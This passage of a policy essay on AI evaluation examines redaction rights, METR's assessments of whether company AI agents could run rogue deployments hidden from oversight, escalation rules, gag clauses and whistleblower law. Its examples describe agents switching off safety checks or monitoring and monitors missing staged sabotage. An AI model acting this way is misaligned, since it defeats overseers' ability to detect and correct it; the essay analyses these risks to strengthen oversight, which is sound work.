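| Unlimited redaction | "The monitoring missed [removed] of thirty acts" | The monitoring missed something, but it could be one act or all thirty |
| Narrow redaction, with every cut marked | "The monitoring missed eleven of thirty acts. We removed a description of how it works, which does not affect our conclusion" | The finding is Larch's own, and the gap is harmless if Larch judged it correctly |
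| Advance notice only | The same finding, as much detail as Larch thinks safe, and Corvane's reply | Larch alone is responsible for anything missing |

If the results are fully confidential, readers may take the fact that Corvane was tested as evidence that it passed. An approval right affects the text even if Corvane never refuses a report, because Larch may leave out sentences that it expects Corvane to reject. Larch should at least be free to announce the assessment when it begins, so that readers notice if no report follows.

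An unlimited right to redact can give a developer almost as much control over a report as a right to approve it. Almost everything that evaluators learn inside a company is nonpublic until they publish it, so a right to remove any nonpublic information covers most of their findings. The main advantage of redaction over approval is that readers may be able to see where something was removed, but they lose this advantage if the developer can cut text without marking the cut.

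Under narrow redaction, the developer may cut only listed kinds of information. If it gets only advance notice, it can read a draft, point out errors and prepare a reply, but the evaluator decides what to change. Larch would still hold back dangerous details under these terms, and it might still soften its criticism to keep Corvane's goodwill.

### From the 2023 pilots to comments on redactions

METR started with the weakest terms. Its non-disclosure agreements for early work on GPT-4 and Claude gave it no "right or responsibility to disclose" its findings to anyone outside the companies. The public learned about the GPT-4 tests from OpenAI's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model. Readers knew about two important limitations of the tests only because OpenAI chose to mention them there: the testers never had the final version of the model, and they could not fine-tune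 it, meaning train it further for particular tasks.

By 2025 METR could publish its own report on an OpenAI model, but only with OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it includes give OpenAI more power than that. Evaluators must get written approval before they publish, and the excerpts set no deadline for an answer and no limit on the reasons for refusing. OpenAI can therefore block a whole report, although it would need only the power to remove specific information to protect its secrets.

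The contracts also define confidential information broadly, to include the evaluator's own work for OpenAI and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator may therefore need permission even to disclose that its publications require approval. Results from unreleased models are confidential too, and this applies to each version of a model. If an evaluator finds a problem in an early version that OpenAI never releases, the finding can stay secret after a later version goes on sale. One excerpt makes an exception for noncommercial research on the publicly available version. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts, which show roughly what evaluators sign.

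METR published its 2025 report on GPT-5 after such a review. Sato, a METR employee, later listed the removed material: details of a checklist of assurances that METR had sought from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Such a list takes little work to produce, and every evaluator whose report has cuts should publish one. It doesn't help when a developer refuses to approve a report, because readers never learn that the report exists.

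For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR read the unredacted text and gave the public an outside opinion on whether Anthropic's planned cuts were appropriate. For example, Anthropic told METR how much more effective computing power it had used for each new model than for the previous one. This figure mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the new models being similar to older ones, and METR could check it when the public could not.

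METR also had to assume that Anthropic answered many of its questions in good faith, and warned that the process would not work if a developer tried to game it. A reviewer who comments on redactions can judge only what the developer has shown her.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR persuaded four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to join a pilot assessment without the right to approve the result. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an unusually frank account of the process.

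Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues add that the companies answered METR's detailed questionnaire on their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what nonpublic information METR could use publicly. METR then wrote a single public report, in which it concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against attempts to detect and stop them.

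METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication as a notice, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. The companies had no control over METR's wording, but each could remove or anonymize any nonpublic information about itself.

METR marked these removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. It did not mark the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. Readers who trust METR's judgment can infer that no unmarked cut would have changed its conclusions, but they cannot tell how many cuts there were or which company asked for the most.

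A company could also leave the pilot for any reason before it approved any nonpublic information for the report, and the public would not learn that it had taken part. Readers therefore cannot know whether more companies started than the four METR names.

Suppose six companies join an assessment, and their monitoring misses 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 60 percent of staged acts of sabotage. The average is 25 percent. If the two worst companies withdraw and the report doesn't mention it, the published average falls to 12.5 percent, and the industry appears to miss half as much sabotage as it does.

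Letting companies leave silently weakens the reassuring half of METR's conclusion more than the critical half. If agents could start rogue deployments at the companies that stayed, a worse result at one that left would only add to the concern. But METR's finding that agents could not make those deployments highly robust might not have held at any company that left. Charnock and colleagues describe a better exit clause, under which the developer can block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the assessment, so readers at least know which company to ask.

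METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit. That need also influenced which redactions METR contested, since it set a "relatively high bar" for objecting. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Despite these influences, METR stands by its conclusions.

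Leaving out a weak claim is often good editing, but METR describes these omissions as an effect of its relationships, so it might have kept a flattering claim with equally weak support. Evaluators can reduce this bias by requiring the same standard of evidence for praise and criticism, and by asking a colleague who has no dealings with the companies to check the omissions.

Avoiding comparisons between companies may do more harm. Customers and legislators would like to know which company has the worst monitoring, and that company has less reason to improve if nobody can tell. Still, METR might not have recruited four competitors for a first attempt if it had promised to rank them. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Now that these four companies have taken part publicly, METR could reasonably ask them to announce the next round before it begins, so that none could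 drop out unnoticed.

### Later terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's terms did not keep improving. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident that summer, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, so only that description was guaranteed to be published. OpenAI did not use this power to hide the whole investigation, and according to Charnock and colleagues, the report explains the significance of the redactions.

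In October Anthropic had even more power over METR's review of its risk report. It could have vetoed the review, but let it appear uncut. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, but a promise to publish doesn't settle what the company may remove first. METR has now published principles for its work with AI companies. These show what METR aims for, but the terms of each contract can differ, so readers should check each report for the terms that applied.

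Under its confidentiality policy, METR tells its staff to base any comments about AI companies on public information only. Inside METR, evaluators refer to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the people working on an evaluation may see the model's answers. Developers would share much less without such precautions. But once METR accepts a cut, its staff cannot mention the missing fact in an interview or a social media post. This makes the wording of the report all the more important, and METR has to contest a bad redaction before publication.

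### What a developer may remove

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed limits on redaction. Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei would let developers remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. This is much better than a right to remove anything nonpublic, but a developer could still interpret each category too broadly.

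Security-sensitive information includes the steps for getting past a safeguard. The need to keep these steps secret usually ends or shrinks when the developer fixes the weakness. Larch should therefore be able to publish the details once Corvane fixes the weakness or a set period, such as 90 days, has passed. Without a time limit, Corvane could keep the details secret by never fixing the weakness.

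Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, but generally not the underlying facts. If Corvane's lawyer writes a memo about an incident, Larch should not quote the memo, but it can describe the incident from the logs. Corvane might also keep the memo from Larch altogether. Charnock and colleagues note that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them, which gives its lawyers a reason to refuse to share them.

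Third-party confidentiality covers information such as customers' data and suppliers' designs. Removing names is usually enough to protect it. If one of Corvane's agents deleted a hospital's records, the public needs to know that this happened, but not which hospital it was.

"Commercially sensitive" is the easiest category to abuse, because bad news about a company's safety almost always has commercial consequences. The term should cover only information that would help a competitor build or sell something, and damage to the company's reputation should not count.

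Even this definition leaves difficult cases. Suppose Corvane lets AI agents change its training code without a person checking each change, which makes its research 30 percent faster. Larch samples 200 of the changes and finds that 14, or 7 percent, switched off a safety check without anyone at Corvane noticing. Corvane asks Larch to remove the whole passage because rivals could use it.

Corvane's objection is reasonable, because its rivals would learn that the method works and how much time it saves, and some might copy it without fixing the problem. But the passage also contains the most important safety finding in the report. Larch can leave out how Corvane set up the agents and replace "30 percent faster" with "faster". It should keep the fact that nobody checked the changes, even though this gives rivals a hint, because readers cannot understand the risk without it. It should also keep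 the figure of 14 out of 200, which would not help anyone build a better model.

Larch can test Corvane's objection to that number by asking whether Corvane would still have wanted to hide it if Larch had found no harmful changes. If Corvane would have put that result in a press release, its objection is to the bad news. Before Larch begins, Corvane could list the kinds of facts it considers commercially sensitive, which would make this test less hypothetical. An outside arbitrator who may see the disputed passage should settle any disagreement within a week or two, because even a narrow list gives Larch little protection if Corvane alone decides what fits a category.

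The test works less well when the embarrassing finding is also the commercial secret. How much AI speeds up a company's own research matters to anyone worried about losing control of AI, but it also shows rivals how far ahead the company is. Brinsa pointed out that the claim that the speed-up was below double was worded with more certainty in the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report than in the private one. The company might want to hide the exact figure whether it was high or low.

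Larch could handle such a case by publishing a range, such as 1.7 to 2.3 times. If even a range would reveal too much, Larch should at least be free to say whether the developer's public statements fit the private evidence. It should also say whether the missing material makes the risk look higher or lower. This is more useful than a note that a redaction is "material", because readers can't tell from such a note which way the missing material would change their view of the risk.

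### When publication is not enough

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter, which is too slow for a weakness that AI agents could exploit right away. Some findings are also too dangerous to publish in full, and a developer may ignore a critical report. Evaluators therefore need a way to escalate findings to someone with more power to act on them.

METR's March 2026 placement at Anthropic seems to have had no formal procedure for getting problems fixed. It worked well at least once, when METR found a bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later. But METR's public report describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix something. Engineers are likely to fix a small bug quickly even without a procedure, but they may not have the authority to delay a product launch or switch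 off a profitable system.

The least demanding formal option is to take complaints to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Charnock and colleagues propose making this person formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response. That prevents the team under assessment from quietly handling complaints about its own work. But this person also works for the company, and may lack the power to impose an expensive fix or have reasons to play down the problem.

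Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples. Such a body helps only if it is independent of management and can compel the company to act. Evaluators should also be able to report to it directly, because management could soften their findings when summarizing them.

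Under the last route, the evaluator would write a largely unredacted report for a named government body, perhaps only if it suspects a breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. Developers may be less willing to give access to evaluators who can do this. Charnock and colleagues expect the route to be difficult to arrange while assessments are voluntary, but recommend it when the company's own oversight has failed. The government's options would depend on its legal powers, and a testing institute may only be able to pass the warning on.

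Charnock and colleagues leave open which findings should trigger escalation. The contract should answer this with events and deadlines, since the two sides will rarely agree in the middle of a crisis on what counts as "serious". Larch's contract with Corvane could work like this:

1. If Larch finds a way for agents to act unmonitored, it tells Corvane's head of safety within a day and gets a written answer within three working days.
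2. If the answer is late or Larch considers it inadequate, Larch writes directly to the board's safety committee.
3. If the weakness is still open two weeks later, Larch may report it to a named government body. If lives are at risk, it may do so immediately.
4. None of these steps postpones Larch's public report, although Larch may hold back dangerous details until the agreed date.

Without the last term, Corvane could use escalation to delay bad news, arguing that Larch should say nothing while the board considers the matter. Corvane should also publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the rest. OpenAI did part of this in 2025, when outside assessors reviewed how it had estimated the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had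 declined the others.

The contract should name in advance the government body that will receive the evaluator's full report, because officials may not get it by asking later. In November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about its redactions to METR's latest report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because it was too commercially sensitive. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. UK AISI may be better placed than a parliamentary committee to keep trade secrets. It already tests unreleased models, and a developer that trusts it with those has less reason to withhold an evaluator's full report.

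## Freeing former employees from contracts that silence them

A parliamentary committee that cannot get an unredacted report can still question the company's former employees. They know which records exist, which meetings led to a launch date and which written policies nobody follows. An evaluator could spend months inside Corvane without learning of an incident log that a former engineer would mention right away.

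Former employees can also contradict a company's account of itself. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term AI risks had left in the past several months. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that the chief executive, Sam Altman, "had directly lied to employees" about his part in the company's exit practices (Fortune, 2025). Less than two weeks later, Fortune reported, several of the twelve signed an open letter opposing OpenAI's plan to restructure.

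Former employees can be mistaken, out of date or resentful, and Markov worked for Anthropic, a rival, when he made his declaration. Evaluators should treat what former employees tell them as leads to check. Evaluators also hire former employees, as METR did with the former OpenAI researcher in Bak-Coleman's example, so a contract that someone signed on leaving a developer can still restrict her when she has to assess that developer.

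### How a company keeps its hold

Employees usually sign confidentiality terms when they join, which forbid them to reveal nonpublic information even after they leave. A non-disparagement agreement also forbids criticism that reveals no such information. When Larch publishes how much sabotage Corvane's monitoring missed, a former Corvane employee who signed only confidentiality terms can call the result a disgrace, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid this.

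Some agreements also forbid signers to mention that the agreement exists, so they cannot warn a future employer about it. A journalist who calls ten former employees and hears no complaints may conclude that they left happily.

Companies can enforce silence by threatening to cancel a former employee's vested shares or to exclude her from tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. Exclusion is also a serious threat, because she may own shares worth millions and be unable to turn them into cash.

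Either threat can work even if the company never carries it out. If a former employee with $3 million in shares thinks that criticizing the company carries a one in ten chance of losing them, her expected loss from speaking is $300,000. She usually gains nothing by speaking, because the benefit goes to the public.

### OpenAI's exit papers

On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox published the exit terms that OpenAI had been giving departing staff. According to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), the terms forbade former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

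Kokotajlo had refused. He had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He later estimated that the equity he thought he was giving up would have been at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining, but had kept his right to criticize OpenAI.

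Five days later Piper published some of the documents in Vox. According to one letter, departing employees who wanted to keep their vested equity were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". In two cases the papers expired after only seven days. When one person asked for another week to review them, a company representative repeated the seven-day deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect the equity.

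One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave it complete discretion over who could sell. They also let it reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed.

A court may well have refused to enforce these terms, because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual". But to test the terms, a former employee would have had to risk that equity and fight a company then valued at about $80 billion.

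Altman apologized on May 18. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Altman had signed the holding company's papers in April 2023, and Kwon had signed a letter containing the 60-day rule. Executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew about the provision when he signed. Altman's assurance about vested equity also did not address the main complaint, which was that the threat of losing it had kept people quiet.

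OpenAI then reversed the policy, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On May 23 it wrote to former staff that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. If so, Kokotajlo had not lost his shares. The letter also dropped non-solicitation terms, which typically stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024).

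Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI's release covered a majority of former employees. It excluded those with mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticize the employee. These people probably had more bargaining power than most, so some of them may have been senior and well informed. OpenAI could have released them too and still kept its own promise.

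The company was also vague about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That leaves open whether they could sell if they had refused to sign or had criticized it.

### The right to warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies know far more about the risks than they are required to disclose, and that as long as government oversight is weak, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They also argued that whistleblower laws gave employees too little protection, because these laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

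The letter asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics through their vested equity. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization, and for a culture that lets staff raise concerns in public while protecting trade secrets. Finally, it asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

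The last request is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that employees should try a good anonymous channel first, but did not say who decides that it has failed. A company could keep saying that it was still considering the matter, and an employee could treat any disagreement as failure. A deadline for a reasoned answer would help, as would an outside body to decide whether the answer was adequate.

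Seven signatories gave their names, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at a frontier developer. All four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. They could lose their jobs as well as their equity, so ending OpenAI's old exit terms would not have removed all their worries.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint by Kokotajlo in the accompanying press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that the employees' agreements might have kept them from saying more. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether someone has no evidence or is not allowed to share it. Gag clauses therefore also harm employees whose accusations are true, because the accusations become easier to dismiss.

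### Anthropic's severance agreements

That summer Anthropic faced similar criticism, and one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, replied on an internet forum. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had concluded that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June 1, about two weeks after the first Vox report.

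McCandlish said that anyone who had signed an agreement was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A former employee who had left in mid-2022 replied that his agreement explicitly forbade him to discuss it. Anthropic then said it was not denying that confidential agreements existed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later critique of the company, repeats the charge that McCandlish's wording was a lie. Others thought McCandlish might not have known about the clause. The former employee did not think Anthropic had behaved that badly, and the company released him from the whole agreement.

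| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What people risked by refusing to sign | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Severance pay |
| Could they mention the agreement? | No | Not in at least one case |
| What the company promised in 2024 | Release from the ban on criticism, unless it was mutual | Freedom to mention the agreement, and no enforcement over safety concerns |

Anthropic's practice was less coercive, because severance pay is usually extra money that a departing employee can turn down. Many companies put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, since they may be unable to answer a bitter former employee in public without revealing private facts about other staff. For a bakery, this is a reasonable bargain between two parties. But a frontier developer's severance agreement also affects the public, who lose information about a risk to themselves and get nothing in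 return.

Anthropic's promise to former staff in general was also narrower than OpenAI's. A former employee could not be sure whether "safety" covered Anthropic's lobbying or its board's independence, and she might have to ask Anthropic before criticizing the company.

### Have the clauses returned?

No frontier developer appears to have published its standard exit agreement for 2025 or 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic made promises about their exit agreements in 2024, but outsiders cannot check what their departing employees sign today. Even less is public about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

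The indirect evidence is mildly encouraging. Former OpenAI employees openly criticized the company in the spring of 2025. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years and warned about AI in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave. This does not show that the old clauses are back, because departing employees commonly lose unvested shares and a critic may not want to own part of the company he criticizes. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn concerned confidential information, not exit terms (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

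Public critics of a company are also a biased sample, because it leaves out people who are barred from criticizing the company. Asking former employees whether they are free to speak can help identify those people. Suppose 50 people have left Corvane, and ten of them have signed non-disparagement agreements that they must keep secret. All 50 are asked, and 30 of the 40 who are free to speak say so. The other ten stay silent, as do the ten who signed, so half of the silent group has signed, compared with one in five of the original 50. In 2024, some former OpenAI employees volunteered that they were free to speak. Others said nothing, including some in policy and evaluation jobs, though many people dislike making public statements.

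Developers could settle the question by publishing their standard exit papers and reporting each year how many people signed different terms and whether any of those terms restrict criticism. This would reveal no trade secrets.

### Where secrecy should end

Developers have good reasons to stop both former employees and evaluators from revealing security details, personal data and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. A ban on criticism protects none of this information. If a former employee tells damaging lies, the company can respond or sue for defamation.

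Contracts often treat everything nonpublic as confidential. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who signed the letter, separates trade secrets from other confidential information. He defines a trade secret as information about how a company's systems work that would help another organization copy them and weaken the company's competitive advantage. Other confidential information includes internal discussions and safety systems that give the company no such advantage.

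Suppose a former Corvane engineer wants to make three statements:

1. "I don't trust Corvane's managers to put safety before a launch date."
2. "Corvane announced that it had finished its safety tests before release. It finished them nine days afterward."
3. "Any agent can switch off Corvane's monitoring by sending this command." The command follows.

The first statement is an opinion and reveals nothing. Only a non-disparagement agreement would forbid it, and no frontier developer should have that power.

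The second would probably break an ordinary confidentiality agreement, since the date is nonpublic. But it would not help a rival build a model or an attacker break in, it reveals nothing about anyone's private life, and it corrects a false public claim about safety. Corvane's contract should allow her to publish it, although she should first check that the tests themselves finished late, not just the paperwork. She does not need to publish the emails that prove it, and could show them to an evaluator.

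The third could help someone do serious harm. She should give the command to Corvane and, if Corvane does nothing, to a government body that can keep it secure. She should still be free to tell the public that agents could switch off the monitoring and that Corvane knew. If even that would lead attackers to the weakness, she should wait until it is repaired or a fixed deadline passes.

### A regulator who may not criticize

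Anneke left Corvane with $150,000 in severance pay. In return, she promised never to disparage the company or mention the promise. A national testing body hires her for her knowledge of AI agents, and two years later asks her to lead its assessment of Corvane's monitoring.

In her tests, the monitoring misses eleven of thirty staged acts of sabotage. She could safely write that it caught nineteen, but not that it is inadequate or worse than Pellam's, or that Corvane should delay a release. Her contract may exempt statements that the law requires her to make, but no law requires anyone to write a critical report in a voluntary assessment. She might win in court, but she would rather avoid a lawsuit.

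The problem of softened findings is worst for readers of her report, because she has a reason to soften every adverse finding about Corvane.

Anneke should recuse herself, but the secrecy clause forbids her to say why. Her employer may refuse an unexplained request, or grant it and leave her in charge of the people who take over from her. Corvane knows about the agreement and can remind her of it in a friendly phone call.

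Recusal from one report also doesn't cover her other work. Suppose she helps set the pass mark for monitoring at every company. Corvane's system catches 63 percent of the staged acts, so it passes if the mark is 60 percent and fails if it is 80. She would have to recuse herself from that decision, from comparing Corvane with its rivals, and from choosing which company to test next. If she ran the testing body, she would have to give up much of her job.

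The testing body should therefore have dealt with the agreement before it hired her. It could ask every candidate from a developer to confirm in writing that she is free to criticize her former employer. Anneke could not truthfully sign, and she could decline without revealing anything. The testing body could then ask Corvane to release everyone it employs or may employ, so that the request doesn't identify her. The release should include these terms:

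1. It covers all criticism, in official reports and in private life, and is not limited to "safety concerns".
2. She may disclose the old agreement and its terms.
3. It is permanent and also binds Corvane's related companies, including any that hold its employees' shares.
4. Corvane will not cancel her equity, or exclude her from a sale of shares, because of anything she says or writes.
5. If the agreement was mutual, both sides are free, so that Corvane can answer her in public.
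6. Her remaining duty of confidentiality covers only trade secrets, security details and personal data. It does not stop her from telling her colleagues which records to request.

A senior executive with authority to bind the company should sign the release. A promise not to enforce the old agreement is weaker, because new management could reverse it and Anneke would have to write every report with that risk in mind.

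If Corvane refuses, the testing body should hire somebody else for any job that involves assessing AI companies, and should say publicly that Corvane would not grant its standard release. An employee who is about to leave Corvane and hopes to work for an evaluator can simply decline to sign, if she can afford to lose the severance pay.

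## Protecting staff and evaluators who disclose problems

Corvane can fire an employee for what she tells Larch, even if she never signed a non-disparagement agreement. It can also ban or sue an outside researcher who tests its model without permission. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for certain reports, but they mostly cover illegal conduct, a limit that the right to warn letter criticizes.

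Suppose Ines, who works on Corvane's monitoring team, discovers that AI agents can switch the monitoring off. Her managers keep using the agents while they look for a fix. No statute specifically requires Corvane to monitor its agents. Ines could tell Larch, a newspaper or California's attorney general, and her protection depends on which she chooses.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping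 its developer's control. Ines's discovery might qualify, but she would have to explain how it could lead to harm on that scale.

She can also report a violation of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so if Corvane's framework promises to monitor every agent, the gap in monitoring may be illegal.

SB 53 protects Ines if she reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate, but not if she goes to Larch or a newspaper. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesman at Corvane who noticed the same gap would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which applies only to suspected violations of the law. SB 53 does not cover contractors or outside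 evaluators. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers. SB 53 also does not mention former employees, although its ban on contracts that prevent protected reports probably applies to a severance agreement that a departing employee signs.

Retaliation is difficult to prove under any law. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier for employees to win, because an employee has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had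 legitimate reasons to dismiss her anyway. But concerns about a product's effect on children would rarely meet the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so SB 53 might not have helped this executive.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and inform directors every quarter. *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI told Axios it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline". Informing directors is the more useful requirement, because a manager can otherwise ignore a hotline.

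### Federal and European law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect reports of a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if the company's conduct is legal. It sets no minimum number of deaths and is not limited to safety staff, so it would also cover a salesman. It would protect independent contractors too, and its ban on blacklisting would help people who had left the company. Protected reports could go to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employee's own managers, but not to evaluators or journalists. In August 2026, federal protection still consisted only of what Sayidali and colleagues called "current proposals".

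Federal securities law has a narrower but stronger rule. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It protects contractors, former employees and outside evaluators as well as current staff, and it covers private companies. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million because its settlement agreements had discouraged clients from volunteering information to the SEC. If Corvane has told investors that it monitors all its agents, Ines can tell the SEC that this may be false. The rule probably won't help her if Corvane has told investors nothing about monitoring. A separate ban on retaliation protects employees who report to the SEC, but an evaluator who loses access to a model after reporting would probably have no claim.

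The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers the widest range of people, including contractors, former workers, job applicants and anyone else who learned of a breach through work. It has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that leaves a known gap in its monitoring of agents may be in breach, even though no article mentions such monitoring. The directive also protects organizations connected to the whistleblower. If one of Larch's testers reported Corvane to the European Commission's AI Office, Corvane could not lawfully cancel Larch's contract in retaliation.

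The directive can also protect Ines if she goes to a newspaper, provided that she has already reported to an authority that took no appropriate action, normally within three months, or that she has reasonable grounds to believe the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. She would need legal advice, because each member state has its own version of the rules and it is unclear how far they protect an engineer in San Francisco who works for an American company.

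| Law | Can it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Former employees | Contractors | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic | Not mentioned | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | At least against blacklisting | Yes, if independent contractors | Only if they work for the developer as contractors |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No, needs a possible securities violation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
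| EU directive | No, but the AI Act's duties are broad | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they learned of the breach through work |

None of these laws lists third-party evaluators among the people an employee may safely report to. This gap is serious now that Anthropic and OpenAI invite evaluators into their offices. Ines has more protection if she writes to an attorney general, whose office may have no one able to test her claim, than if she tells an evaluator working beside her.

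### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

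Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, although he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

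Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their account on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They said the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along. Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

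Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. He said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. In a separate post, he said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

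OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox without a label. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

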